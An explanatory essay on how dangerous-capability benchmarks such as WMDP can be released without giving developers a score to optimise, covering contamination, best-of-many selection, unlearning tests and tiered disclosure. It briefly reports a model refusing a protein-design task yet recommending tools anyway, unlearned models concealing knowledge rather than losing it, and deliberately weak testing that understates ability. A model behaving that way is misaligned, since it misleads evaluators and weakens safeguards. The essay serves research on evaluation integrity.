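# Releasing dangerous-capability benchmarks without giving developers a target to optimise

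## What a dangerous-capability benchmark reveals when it is released

A dangerous-capability benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that measures how well an AI model can do something that would help cause serious harm, such as growing a pathogen or breaking into a computer network. In many of these benchmarks, a tester puts questions (items) to the model, compares its replies with an answer key and reports the percentage correct. The benchmark's owner is the body that writes the items and decides who may see or run them, and the developer is the organisation that trains the model. Sometimes the same company is both.

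In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) publicly released the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry that cost more than $200,000 to develop. Other owners keep some tests private. In its *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), Meta divided its biology tests into public ones (including WMDP), private tests of dual-use skills, and private tests of work that maps directly onto harmful biological agents.

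In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) proposed that developers use dangerous-capability tests to decide whether to train a model, how to deploy it and how tightly to secure it. Companies and governments now base high-stakes release decisions partly on such tests, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. In its September 2026 safety documentation, OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability on the company's own scale.

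### Why people want to share them

Outside researchers want the test items. Li and colleagues complained that developers' private tests held back research on reducing misuse, and that each covered only a few routes to harm, so a low score was little evidence about the others. Governments want to know what a reported score means. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's innovation ministry, asks evaluators to disclose enough for a reader to interpret a result, judge its quality and, where feasible, repeat the test. Developers also have reasons to publish. Outsiders are more likely to believe a safety claim they can check, and Shevlane and colleagues point out that one developer's alarming result can warn others against a risky training method.

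*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) makes the most demanding proposal, that evaluators should routinely publish each item, the test conditions, the model's response and its score. It argues that a total score cannot show whether skill, faulty items or leaked answers produced it. To show that publishing this data is practical, the paper presents a collection of more than 10.7 million responses to over 160,000 items. The proposal applies where release is "legally and ethically feasible", which leaves open whether evaluators should publish questions about weapons.

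Publishing a test also makes developers more likely to use it. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that the biological-risk tests developers reported most often were publicly described benchmarks, and that all of these had quickly saturated, meaning that scores had risen too high to be of much use. The saturation is probably not due to publication alone, because models have also become much better at biology. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that the model outscored every human expert on each of SecureBio's four knowledge benchmarks.

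### The parts of a benchmark

A benchmark's owner can release some parts of it and withhold others. To illustrate the parts with a harmless example, suppose that reviving sourdough were a dangerous skill and that a benchmark contained this item: "A sourdough starter has sat unfed in a refrigerator for three weeks and no longer rises. Will keeping it at 25 °C and feeding it twice a day usually revive it within a week?" The answer is yes.

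| Part | In the sourdough benchmark | What a reader learns |
|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose and design | "Measures practical troubleshooting; two bakers checked every item" | Which skill worries the owner, and why the test might measure it |
| Item | The question above | The topic, and which details matter |
| Answer key | "Yes" | The fact itself |
| Scoring rule | One point per exact match, averaged over all items | What kind of reply earns credit |
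| Model transcript | The prompt and the model's full reply, with its feeding schedule | The item, often the answer, and a worked method |
| Item-level result | "Model A: correct on item 17" | Where a particular model is weak |
| Total score | 61% | How able the model is overall |

In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues divide this list into content and design. They define a benchmark's *content* as its questions, its answer key, the rule for matching replies to the key and the method of adding up the score. They define its *design* as the ability it is meant to measure and the evidence that the scores do measure it. They would keep content private and make design public, much as the owners of the SAT, the American college admission test, keep live questions secret but publish specifications and validation studies.

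The distinction is useful but needs care with dangerous subjects, because the design can also be sensitive. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reserves fully specified threat models for trusted networks. Transcripts and results fall outside both categories because they come from running the benchmark on a model, but they can still reveal the content. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes, defines a transcript broadly enough to include the prompts as well as the replies, so publishing complete transcripts also publishes the items.

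Recommendations on the scoring rule also differ. Truong and colleagues want to hide it, while ISED wants evaluators to disclose the formula or code and any instructions to graders. Disclosure carries almost no risk for yes/no items. For open-ended answers, which SecureBio grades against a rubric, the grader's instructions may amount to an answer key, so ISED's exception for material that could assist misuse would presumably apply.

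Some people reject the compromise altogether. Truong and colleagues describe one camp that would publish everything and keep writing new items to deal with leaks, and another that would accept secrecy to get a trustworthy score. The case for full openness is weaker for a dangerous-capability benchmark than for a mathematics test, because new items can restore a spoiled measurement but cannot make a published dangerous fact secret again.

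### Three harms from one item

**Hazardous knowledge reaches people.** A novice can learn from the sourdough question, even without its answer, to think about temperature and feeding. Two hundred such questions would make a fair syllabus, since experts have already picked out the steps where people get stuck. If the answer key is released too, the novice also gets the facts.

Li and colleagues tried to avoid this by asking about precursors, neighbours and components of the knowledge that worried them. Experts struck out questions they considered sensitive, two more experts checked every biology and chemistry question, and outside lawyers helped review the set against US export controls. The team kept 122 sensitive biosecurity questions unreleased as a held-out set. Two models scored about as well on these as on the public biology questions, both before and after the team tried to remove the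 models' hazardous knowledge. This is decent evidence that milder questions can stand in for dangerous ones, though both models were fairly small and dated from 2023.

Publishing a benchmark result can be hazardous even if the test items stay secret. Shevlane and colleagues recall the remark that the most valuable secret about the atomic bomb in the 1940s was that it was possible. Similarly, if people heard that a model had revived a sourdough starter every baker thought dead, they would learn that the attempt was worth making.

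**Answers reach training data.** Suppose somebody posts the sourdough item on a forum with its answer, "yes", and a developer's web crawler collects the page. The developer's next model answers the item correctly, but it may still be unable to give useful advice about a starter that smells of nail varnish. The presence of benchmark items or answers in a model's training data is called contamination.

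*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports how far this has gone with public tests of ordinary abilities. The researchers gave four base models (models that have had only the first, general stage of training) a few solved examples and a test question, then let them keep writing after they had answered. They counted how many other test items, none of them in the prompt, each model wrote out in full with the reference answer. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the coding benchmark HumanEval and 35% of the science benchmark GPQA-Main. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base the figures were 9% and zero. When the researchers marked every reproduced item wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks dropped from 85.2 to 68.6, and it fell from first of the four models to last. This scoring may understate a model's ability, because the model might be able to solve an item that it has also memorised. None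 of the 20 is a dangerous-capability benchmark, but WMDP's questions have been on the open web since 2024.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) notes that releasing a single sample question is far less likely to cause trouble than releasing the whole set. Withholding every question doesn't remove the risk entirely. Truong and colleagues observe that anyone testing a model through its developer's online service has to send the full question each time, and the developer may keep a copy.

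Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, count five routes by which information about the answers can reach a model, and a private test set closes only the direct one. The model may have:

- seen the item itself;
- read the documents from which experts wrote the item;
- learned how an event turned out after the item asked for a prediction;
- met so many items of the same pattern that it can skip the reasoning;
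- found the answer during the test, on the web or in a stray file.

When the ability is dangerous, a score gained through the source-document route is still a sound warning about what the model can do for a user. A model that has learned the baking manual can help a baker, though its score may no longer support a claim about its reasoning.

**Developers gain a signal to optimise.** Suppose nobody outside the owner's office sees the item, and the developer hears only that its model scored 61%. The developer changes the training, hears 64%, and keeps the change. The model may have become better at reviving sourdough. Or the answer key may contain 120 yeses and 80 noes, and the model may have learned to say yes more often. That habit is overfitting to the test, a gain on the benchmark's own items that does not carry over to new items of the same kind, and it makes the test less valid. A real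 gain in skill leaves the score valid, but if the skill is dangerous, that gain is what the owner hoped to prevent, and hiding the answers does not prevent it.

A developer can also use the signal to push a score down. Li and colleagues released WMDP partly as a target for "unlearning" methods, which remove knowledge from a model. Their own method cut one model's biology score from 65.5% to 29.3%, where guessing gives 25%, while its score on a general knowledge test fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. The model might have kept the knowledge and merely stopped revealing it, so the team also searched its internal activity for the missing answers. On a second, larger model that had been unlearned the same way, they tried adversarial prompts built from two of the questions. Neither attempt recovered the knowledge. Researchers still use the benchmark this way. *ICCU* (2026) is one example, but the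 subsets it lists add up to 3,668 questions rather than 4,157, so comparing scores across papers takes some caution.

### Whom a release has to allow for

A malicious outsider wants the items, the answer key and the transcripts, either to read or to train a model on, and has little use for the score. Shevlane and colleagues class the datasets as dual-use because they can be misused in this way. Transcripts carry an extra risk because they can show which prompts drew a dangerous answer out of a model.

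Some developers train on the items by accident because they use a large crawl and filter it poorly. These developers are the most likely to respect a request to leave the files out of their training data. Outsiders will find it hard to tell them from developers who cheat, because the reproduced items in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* show that test data got into the training set, but not who put it there or why.

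A developer may want a higher score on a test of dangerous abilities because the knowledge that helps somebody make a virus also helps somebody make a vaccine, and customers pay for that knowledge. Shevlane and colleagues add that dangerous-capability results often track a model's general ability, so a rival can treat them as a ranking and cut corners on safety to catch up. Developers do select favourable results where they can. Truong and colleagues cite a report that Meta tried 27 versions of its Llama 4 model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, and published only the strongest.

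A developer may also want to look safer than it is. Shevlane and colleagues compare this with the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which cars ran clean only during the test. A developer may not even need to cheat, because a half-hearted test also produces a low score. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of GPT-4 Turbo, which at first exploited 5% of the buffer-overflow flaws (a common kind of memory bug) in a cybersecurity benchmark. With better supporting software, the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when it had several. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that a test can establish a minimum for a model's ability but never a maximum. Readers can seldom check how hard the tester tried. Angulo and colleagues found that only 13% of the documents they audited reported the effort spent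 on drawing out the model's best performance. Held-out items don't solve this problem, because a weak attempt produces a low score on new questions too.

One company can want both things at once, a high score to show its customers and a low one to show its regulator.

### A benchmark of 200 items

The sections that follow use one simple benchmark to compare forms of release. It has 200 yes/no items and a hidden answer key, and the owner reports the percentage correct. Each item is worth half a percentage point, so a score of 61% means 122 right answers.

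How far can anyone trust that 61%? NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 notice from the US standards institute, separates two quantities that testers often confuse. *Benchmark accuracy* is how well a model does on these particular items. *Generalized accuracy* is how well it would do over the larger population of similar questions, and this is the "true score" that most readers have in mind. If the 200 items are a random draw from that population, the standard error of the reported score is

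√(p(1 − p) / n),

where *p* is the true score as a fraction and *n* the number of items. At a true score of 50% this gives √(0.25 / 200) = 0.035, or about 3.5 percentage points. About 95 draws in 100 would then put the reported score between 43% and 57%. On a yes/no test, 50% is also what a coin would get, so a reported 55% is weak evidence that the model knows anything. At a true score of 80% the error shrinks to 2.8 points. Halving it takes four times as many items.

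Two hundred questions is a realistic size for a dangerous-capability benchmark. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses 100 questions from a test on human pathogens and 107 of the 279 questions in the Virology Capabilities Test, keeping only those that are text-only. At a true score of 50%, the standard error on each set is about 5 percentage points. The virology questions are harder to guess than yes/no items because each has four to ten statements and only an exact match earns credit.

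The 3.5 points reflect chance in the selection of items, which the owner draws only once. After that, the answer key stays the same, and a model that always gives the same replies always gets the same score. If a developer changes one answer and resubmits, the score rises or falls by exactly half a point, and the developer learns whether the new answer is right.

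## How a benchmark score becomes something to optimise

Developers can raise a score faster than by changing one answer at a time, and some of the faster methods also make the model better at the dangerous task itself. Training on the items requires the whole benchmark, but choosing the best of several model versions requires only each version's total score.

### Training on the items

A developer that has the 200 items and the answer key can deliberately train a model on them. As with accidental contamination, the model learns the listed answers and perhaps a little about the subject, but most of the gain in its score comes from overfitting to the test.

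A model can also gain points without learning any answers, by picking up the question writers' habits. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested for this on WMDP's 1,273 biology questions by showing three models the four answer options without the question. All three chose the right option for 405 of the items, or 32%. If they had guessed independently at random, all three would have been right on about 20. So the options contain clues. Their wording may give the answer away, or a model that knows some biology may be able to spot the one true statement.

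OpenAI has deliberately trained on published dangerous-capability items. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, the company wanted to know how dangerous a skilled attacker could make it. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, trained one private copy to be as capable as possible in biology and another in hacking. The biology training material included WMDP's biology and chemistry questions, so the team could not use WMDP to measure the result and used other tests instead. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) likewise gives no score for the hacking copy on college-level challenges, because that copy had trained on them.

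### Training on similar material

A developer without access to a benchmark's test items can still train on material that resembles them. Singh, Nan and colleagues tested this in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) using conversations from Chatbot Arena, where users compare two anonymous models' replies and vote for the better one. They trained copies of a model on a fixed budget and varied only the share of data from the Arena. As that share rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed test made of Arena-style prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Performance on other tasks improved little, so most of the gain was probably specific to that style of test.

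LMArena, which runs the ranking, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that ArenaHard, with only 500 items and an AI judge, cannot show what would happen on a ranking based on human votes. This is a fair criticism of conclusions about the Arena, but many dangerous-capability benchmarks are also fixed sets of items with automatic grading, so ArenaHard is the closer comparison for them.

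Training a model on material similar to a knowledge test usually teaches it the subject too. Suppose the owner of the sourdough benchmark keeps every item secret and publishes only the design. A developer can still hire two bakers to write 5,000 troubleshooting questions and train its model on those. This is called substitution, because the developer's own items replace the hidden ones. The model becomes better at reviving sourdough, so secrecy keeps the score valid but doesn't prevent the gain in capability.

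Wallace and colleagues used substitution in their biology work. Early experiments showed that the model trailed human experts most at finding faults in laboratory protocols, so they built their own practice items for that skill. Cost is unlikely to stop a determined developer from doing the same, because the attacker Wallace and colleagues considered could spend a seven-figure sum on computing alone, several times what WMDP cost to write.

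If a benchmark's owner also hid the design, outsiders could not judge what the score means, and a company that employs biologists could still guess roughly what a biology test contains.

### Using the scorer as a reward

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. The developer needs test items and an automatic scorer, but does not need to know the answers. Even a hashed answer key could supply the reward, since a program can hash each guess and compare it with the key.

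What the model learns depends on how easily it can score well without the skill. Yes/no questions are poor at training the skill, because random guessing earns the reward half the time and the model can memorise the 200 answers. If another AI model marks essay questions, the first model may learn to write whatever that marker scores highly.

Hacking challenges leave less room for this. In a "capture the flag" exercise, the model must find a hidden piece of text, for example by breaking into a practice system. It is unlikely to guess the text, so a model that often succeeds has usually learned something about breaking in. A model could still succeed by looking up the solution, so Wallace and colleagues blocked websites that carried one.

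Their study, published in August 2025, relied mainly on reinforcement learning and gives some idea of how far deliberate training can raise scores. Biology scores rose substantially. On long written questions about biological threats, the public version of gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while the specially trained copy beat the expert baseline of about 20%. On a multiple-choice test of obscure laboratory know-how, the copy scored one point above o3, which OpenAI offered only through its own service. The copy also beat an expert at the 80th percentile (63%), though not the experts' consensus answers (80%). The copy fell short of the experts at finding faults in protocols, the skill the home-made practice items targeted.

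SecureBio ran four further biology tests. On average, the specially trained copy did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528, a freely downloadable model that had not had the same training.

Training barely changed the hacking scores. On professional-level challenges the gain was within the margin of error, and OpenAI puts the trained copy three points behind o3. The team also tested models on five simulated networks, where a model has to chain together the steps of a whole attack, and every model scored zero without hints.

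Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the biology gain to the model no longer refusing and having a web browser. Much of the rise therefore came from existing ability that refusals had hidden, or from facts the model could look up. Someone intent on harm would get real help either way, but the study is only weak evidence that training towards a test teaches a model much new biology.

It is also weak evidence that such training fails. The model had already had extensive reinforcement learning, so it had less to gain, and the researchers acknowledge that their data sets were small and their tools simple. Models' hacking ability has risen a great deal since, as OpenAI's "Critical" rating for GPT-6 Astra shows.

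### Choosing among versions by score

A developer that learns only the total score can still use it to choose between versions of a model. Companies often finish training with several, made with slightly different data or settings. Choosing the one with the highest score selects for luck as well as ability.

Suppose a developer has 27 equally able versions, each with a true score of 50%, and runs them all on the 200-item benchmark. Each score has a standard error of about 3.5 points. If the versions' errors are independent, the highest of the 27 scores will lie, on average, about 2.0 standard errors above the true value. The expected best score is therefore about

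50 + (2.0 × 3.5) = 57%,

which is 7 points too high. The winner is no more able than the others, and on 200 new items its expected score is 50% again. A developer that wants to look safe can report the worst of the 27 instead, with an expected score of 43%.

The size of the error depends on the number of versions and the length of the test:

| Versions tried | Expected excess of the best score, 200 items | Expected excess, 800 items |
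|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 points | 1.0 point |
| 10 | 5.4 points | 2.7 points |
| 27 | 7.1 points | 3.5 points |
| 100 | 8.9 points | 4.4 points |

These figures are upper estimates, because versions of one model tend to make the same mistakes. If the errors of any two versions have correlation ρ, the excess is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). At a correlation of 0.75 the excess halves, so the best of 27 versions would score about 3.5 points too high on the 200-item test.

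Real versions also differ in ability, so choosing the highest score selects for both ability and luck. Suppose the true scores of the 27 versions have a standard deviation of 3.5 points, the same as the measurement error. The reported scores then have a standard deviation of √(3.5² + 3.5²), or about 5 points, and the highest should be about 10 points above the average. Half of that lead is real and half is luck. A developer that builds its next versions from the winner keeps the real 5 points and can repeat the process. This is hill-climbing, which requires only one score per version. Benchmark owners can slow it by reporting scores less often or less precisely.

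Companies could test many versions of a model privately on Chatbot Arena and publish only the best one's score. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private versions from Meta's Llama 4 tests and 10 from Google, plus another 16 from Meta on a separate ranking for models that handle images. They drew on records of two million Arena comparisons, covering 243 models. To find unreleased models, they also collected random comparisons from the site between January and March 2025. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on Chatbot Arena, as they disclose in the paper.

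The researchers tried to measure how much a company gains in this way. Their simulation is of limited use because the paper gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. In a more informative live test, they entered the same model twice without telling the operators. The two entries scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

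LMArena disputed much of this. It replied that the size of the simulated gain depended on a spread that the researchers had picked arbitrarily, and that the identical entries had overlapping margins of error. It estimated that a company testing 50 versions would gain about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that this gain would fade as new users voted. It said its policy, public since March 2024, let any company test as many versions as the site had room for. It also promised a new rule that if a company had tested more than ten versions in parallel, the winning version's score would count as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes came in.

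The overlapping margins do not answer the criticism, because a company that picks the best of many scores is exploiting noise. The point about fresh votes is better, but it does not apply to a fixed benchmark. The Arena receives new questions every day, whereas the 200 items stay the same, so a version that scored well on them by luck will score just as well next year. Fresh votes also can't remove an advantage that comes from style. The programmer Simon Willison noted on his blog that Arena voters tend to favour bulleted lists and answers of a particular length, which may have little to do with a model's quality.

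### Pushing a score down

Because WMDP is also a target for unlearning, many researchers try to lower models' scores on it. Li and colleagues argued that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge it would need to help with an attack. They did not claim that a model with a high score could help with one, since it might still be unable to combine the facts into a working plan.

The argument is reasonable for a model that nobody has trained against the test. Once researchers compete to lower the number, a low score can have other explanations. The model may still have the knowledge but no longer use it on questions of this kind, or it may have stopped working altogether.

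*Deep Ignorance* identified 405 WMDP questions with clues in their answer options. A model with no biosecurity knowledge that could exploit all of those clues would get these questions right, plus about a quarter of the other 868 by guessing, for a score of 49%. Yet Li and colleagues' own method brought a model down to 29.3%. The comparison is loose, because different models may exploit different clues and some of the clues may require biology. Still, a model that scores close to 25% has probably lost some of its general ability to handle such questions, as well as any knowledge of pathogens it has lost.

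*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) compares 12 unlearning methods on WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions. On Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, three methods changed almost nothing. Four others reduced WMDP accuracy to the level of guessing, but they did it by damaging the model so badly that its accuracy on general questions collapsed too.

Even the most selective method, RMU, was not very selective. It comes from Li and colleagues' project and trains a model to respond to hazardous text with scrambled internal activity. RMU cut WMDP accuracy by 48% of its original value, but it also cut accuracy on ordinary questions about virology, college biology and computer security by 28%. Ataee and Triantafillou then measured how sensitive the model's predictions were to small changes in its parameters. RMU had shifted this measure by 7.0% for hazardous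 text and by 6.0% for harmless text from the same fields.

They then briefly retrained 11 of the 12 models to see whether the lost answers would return. The RMU model's score rose by 27 points, nearly all of the roughly 27 to 29 points that the study's figures imply RMU had removed. The three models that unlearning had barely changed gained less than one point from the same retraining, which suggests that the retraining taught little and mostly restored what was already there. The wrecked models recovered almost nothing, which would look like durable removal to anyone who saw only their WMDP scores.

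The multiple-choice format is part of the problem. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* that multiple-choice accuracy often overstates how well unlearning has worked, because it does not test how a model answers open questions. The format can also hide damage from unlearning, since a model may keep its multiple-choice score on general knowledge but write worse answers.

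Testers usually ask each question only once, which can mislead too. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026) reports experiments in which researchers asked models to correct their first answers to WMDP's biology questions. It concludes that a good deal of knowledge survives unlearning and may return during a conversation.

Researchers typically specify what an unlearning method should remove by giving it a collection of hazardous text. *SHRED* (2026) estimates that this text teaches the answers to only 10–15% of WMDP's cybersecurity questions. A method that removed only what this text teaches could therefore lower the score only slightly, and *SHRED*'s own method lowers it by 3 to 5 points. On this view, the much larger drops from methods such as RMU come from wider disruption to the model. The 10–15% estimate relies on a close reading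 of just five questions, so it could be far off.

A low WMDP score is not enough to show that a model has lost dangerous knowledge. The claim is more convincing if the model still works well on other subjects and its score stays low after retraining. But outsiders could discover that some low scores were misleading only because they had the questions. If Li and colleagues had kept WMDP private, researchers would have had fewer misleading scores to report, but also less chance of detecting them.

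### Would developers climb such a test?

It is not obvious that a developer would want a higher score on a test of dangerous abilities, except in safety studies like OpenAI's. People who follow AI safety argued about this in 2025, after some of the organisations behind WMDP released Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions.

Critics said that benchmarks had been one of the main ways to make models more capable for at least a decade, so people worried about AI should not spend their time writing them. Defenders replied that decision makers need to know how close models are to helping with bioterrorism or cybercrime, or to automating AI research. They did not expect AI researchers to optimise models for bioterrorism or cybercrime tests, but they were much less comfortable about tests of automating AI research.

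The two sides ended up fairly close. The critics limited their claim to abilities that developers have some reason to want, and said they were less worried about tests specific to malicious use. They still worried about dishonest developers, and expected even some of the more honest ones to optimise for biology and chemistry tests that were not specific to weapons. Both sides agreed that developers were more likely to optimise for a general test like Humanity's Last Exam. OpenAI lists that test among the main capability results for gpt-oss, alongside mathematics and science tests, and puts the biological-threat tests under safety.

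The distinction is sensible but less reassuring than it seems. Owners who want to publish a test without spreading hazards replace the most sensitive questions with milder ones, as Li and colleagues did. This moves the test towards ordinary biology, which developers want their models to master, so making a benchmark safer to publish can also make it more attractive to optimise for. Cybersecurity also fits the distinction badly, because customers pay for models that find flaws in software, and attackers need the same skill.

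Protecting a benchmark's validity can also make it easier to optimise for. Once every model has memorised a benchmark, its scores no longer help researchers work out which training methods are best, so guarding it from memorisation preserves that use.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped set up ARC Evals, a group that tests models for dangerous abilities, argued in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023) that publishing what models can and cannot do reduces risk even if it speeds up AI development. The argument covers test tasks as well as results, and mostly concerns the risk of AI takeover rather than weapons. Christiano estimated that the benefits were five to ten times the harm from the acceleration, and called this a wild guess.

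The main benefit of publishing information about what models can do is that fewer people are taken by surprise. Developers who underestimate their models are likely to spend too little on security, and governments respond to evidence of dangerous abilities. Christiano argued that the downside is smaller than it looks because the people advancing AI fastest already know what models can do, so published information mostly informs everyone else.

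Christiano also thought that slower progress later would offset some of the acceleration. The post focuses on agents, systems that use a language model to carry out tasks in many steps. If better information about agents speeds up AI by one day now, it also uses up easy improvements, which Christiano guessed would slow later progress by half a day. An extra day to prepare might be worth twice as much later, when AI is more powerful, in which case the half day gained later would make up for the day lost now.

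Some critics doubted that anyone would make good use of the warning because, they said, nobody has a workable plan for what to do when a test shows that dangerous abilities have arrived. They thought the effort would be better spent on limiting those abilities now. Another reply was that the added risk depends on what would happen anyway. Testing an agent that hobbyists are about to build adds little risk, but building a better one that nobody else would have tried may add a lot.

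A third objection was to Christiano's further claim that progress on agents is good for safety because people can follow the agents' reasoning step by step. The critic expected developers to train agents directly on complicated tasks instead, making the agents harder to check, but still thought sharing information about capabilities was good overall.

Developers have since moved partly in the direction this critic expected. OpenAI, for instance, used reinforcement learning to teach gpt-oss to reason and use tools. This weakens Christiano's case for publishing test tasks, because a developer can now train directly on any task that comes with an automatic scorer. The case for publishing results is stronger, because a developer that already runs its own tests learns little from published results.

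## Releasing part of a benchmark and restricting the rest

Because a developer can train on any task that comes with an automatic scorer, many benchmark owners publish some of their material and hold back the rest. The simplest ways of doing this need no cryptography and rely on other people's promises.

The owner of the sourdough benchmark could publish only a description of its design, stating that it has 200 yes/no questions on practical troubleshooting and that two bakers checked each one. This would keep the questions from novices who might study them and web crawlers that might collect them. But outsiders could not tell whether the questions were hard or whether answering them took any knowledge of baking.

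Publishing one redacted item would help readers see the format and the kind of skill tested without giving away the method. The owner might print "A sourdough starter has sat unfed for [period] and no longer rises. Will [treatment] usually revive it?" SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, redacts model replies in the same way. When it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026, the model sometimes refused a protein-design task and then recommended suitable tools anyway. SecureBio published one such reply with bracketed descriptions in place of the aim and the tools' names, so readers can see how the refusal failed but not what the model recommended.

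### Stand-in questions

Outsiders can't test a model on a redacted question. Li and colleagues wanted outsiders to be able to use WMDP, so they wrote complete questions about less dangerous knowledge as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. They distinguished general knowledge, specialist knowledge closely related to the dangerous knowledge, and the dangerous knowledge itself, and aimed their questions at the middle level.

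Some of the stand-ins are precursors. Research on making existing pathogens more dangerous comes before the design of new ones, so a model without knowledge of the first probably lacks much of what it would need for the second. Others are neighbours. A topic such as chemical synthesis runs from harmless questions to very sensitive ones, and the team picked questions near the boundary. The rest are components. A cyberweapon needs a payload, a trigger and a way to spread, and a question can cover one of these without describing the whole weapon.

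This approach gives the most dangerous topics the least coverage. The biology questions follow the stages of a weapons project, but the team covered the release of a pathogen only through its questions on historical attacks. Some of the laboratory topics consist mainly of knowledge that an unskilled person could find with routine online searches.

Two models scored about as well on the public questions as on the 122 sensitive biology questions that the team removed and kept private, which is the evidence that the stand-ins work. The comparison is rough because there are so few private questions. At an accuracy of about 65%, the private score has a standard error of 4.3 percentage points, so the two scores could differ by up to nine points through chance alone.

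A filter also reflects what people were worried about when it was designed. The cybersecurity questions did not get the extra expert checks because most of the advisers' concerns were about biology and chemistry. A benchmark's owner might weigh cybersecurity differently today, but can't withdraw questions that are already public.

*Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar trade-off. MLCommons is a consortium of companies and academics. Its benchmark measures how often a chatbot gives harmful replies, so it tests a model's safeguards more than its abilities. The team published all 43,090 prompts but left out specialist terms that might have taught readers something, and acknowledged that this made the prompts less effective. It did not publish the models' replies, some of which could have enabled harm.

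### Random subsets and held-out sets

An owner can instead publish only some of the real items. Suppose the sourdough owner picks 100 of the 200 items at random, publishes them and holds out the other 100. Outsiders can then inspect a fair sample of the test. The owner can also compare a model's scores on the two halves, and a much higher score on the public half suggests that the model has seen it.

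The comparison catches only large differences. At a true score of 50%, each half has a standard error of 5 points, and the difference between the halves has one of

√(5² + 5²) ≈ 7 points.

A gap of less than about 14 points between a model's scores on the public and restricted halves could be due to chance. Comparing the scores would easily reveal a model that had memorised the whole public half, but not one that had memorised a tenth of it.

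Comparing scores on the public and private questions can reveal contamination only if the questions were split at random. Li and colleagues kept private the 122 questions that experts judged most sensitive, so a model might do worse on them because the public set was contaminated or because the private questions were harder.

MLCommons now divides its benchmark, AILuminate, into a public practice test and a hidden official one. According to MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard*, suppliers wrote more than twice as many prompts as the test needed, and MLCommons then split them between the two. By 2026 it listed 12,000 prompts per language in each. With that many prompts, a gap of less than two points between a system's scores on the two tests would be noticeable if the prompts were independent. Some are variants of one another, so the real error is larger.

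MLCommons' *Technical Users* page describes a small open-source demonstration test as a 10% random sample of the official test. If this is literally true, about 1,200 of the hidden prompts are public. It may just be loose wording for the practice set, but a benchmark owner needs to be exact about which items have been released.

### Who may see which part

Some groups outside the organisation that owns the benchmark, such as government institutes and other evaluators, could make good use of the hidden material. The Frontier Model Forum proposes three tiers of disclosure for biology evaluations, based on discussions among experts and its member companies. The asterisks mark entries whose tier may change depending on the results.

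| Tier | Who sees it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Everyone | Research question; scientific domain; outline of the methods; full methods and results for public benchmarks; profile of any human participants; limitations; models tested\*; example tasks\*; method of analysis\*; main findings\* |
| 2 | Trusted networks, such as government agencies, known researchers and other developers | Detailed methods; full threat models\*; detailed interpretation of results\*; outline of model enhancements\* |
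| 3 | Those who need it to manage the risk, such as the model's developer, the evaluator and sometimes a government agency | Private datasets; data used to train a model for the test; specific vulnerabilities of a model\* |

A private benchmark's items belong in tier 3. The public should get one example question, with a detail such as the name of the virus removed if necessary. Information about a vulnerability can be shared more widely once the developer has fixed it, or after a set period such as 12 months.

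If evaluators normally name the model they tested and replace the name with asterisks only when the result is alarming, anyone who knows this rule can infer the alarming result from the asterisks. An owner can reduce this problem by deciding before the test what it will publish, but it may then be committed to releasing something it would rather withhold.

The Forum's experts disagreed most clearly about model enhancements, techniques such as extra training or supporting software that bring out a model's best performance. Many wanted evaluators to publish them, but too few agreed, so the enhancements went into tier 2. As a compromise, the Forum suggests publishing the number of hours spent or general principles such as the use of tools. This information matters a great deal when a model scores low, because readers who don't know what the testers tried can't tell whether the model is weak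 or the testers made too little effort.

Some experts also wanted developers to be more open when they claim that a model *lacks* a dangerous ability. Outsiders have more reason to check such a claim, and the results should contain less that could cause harm. This is a good argument for publishing the methods and perhaps the model's replies, but not the questions, which are just as hazardous for people to read when the model gets them wrong.

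### What developers left out in 2025

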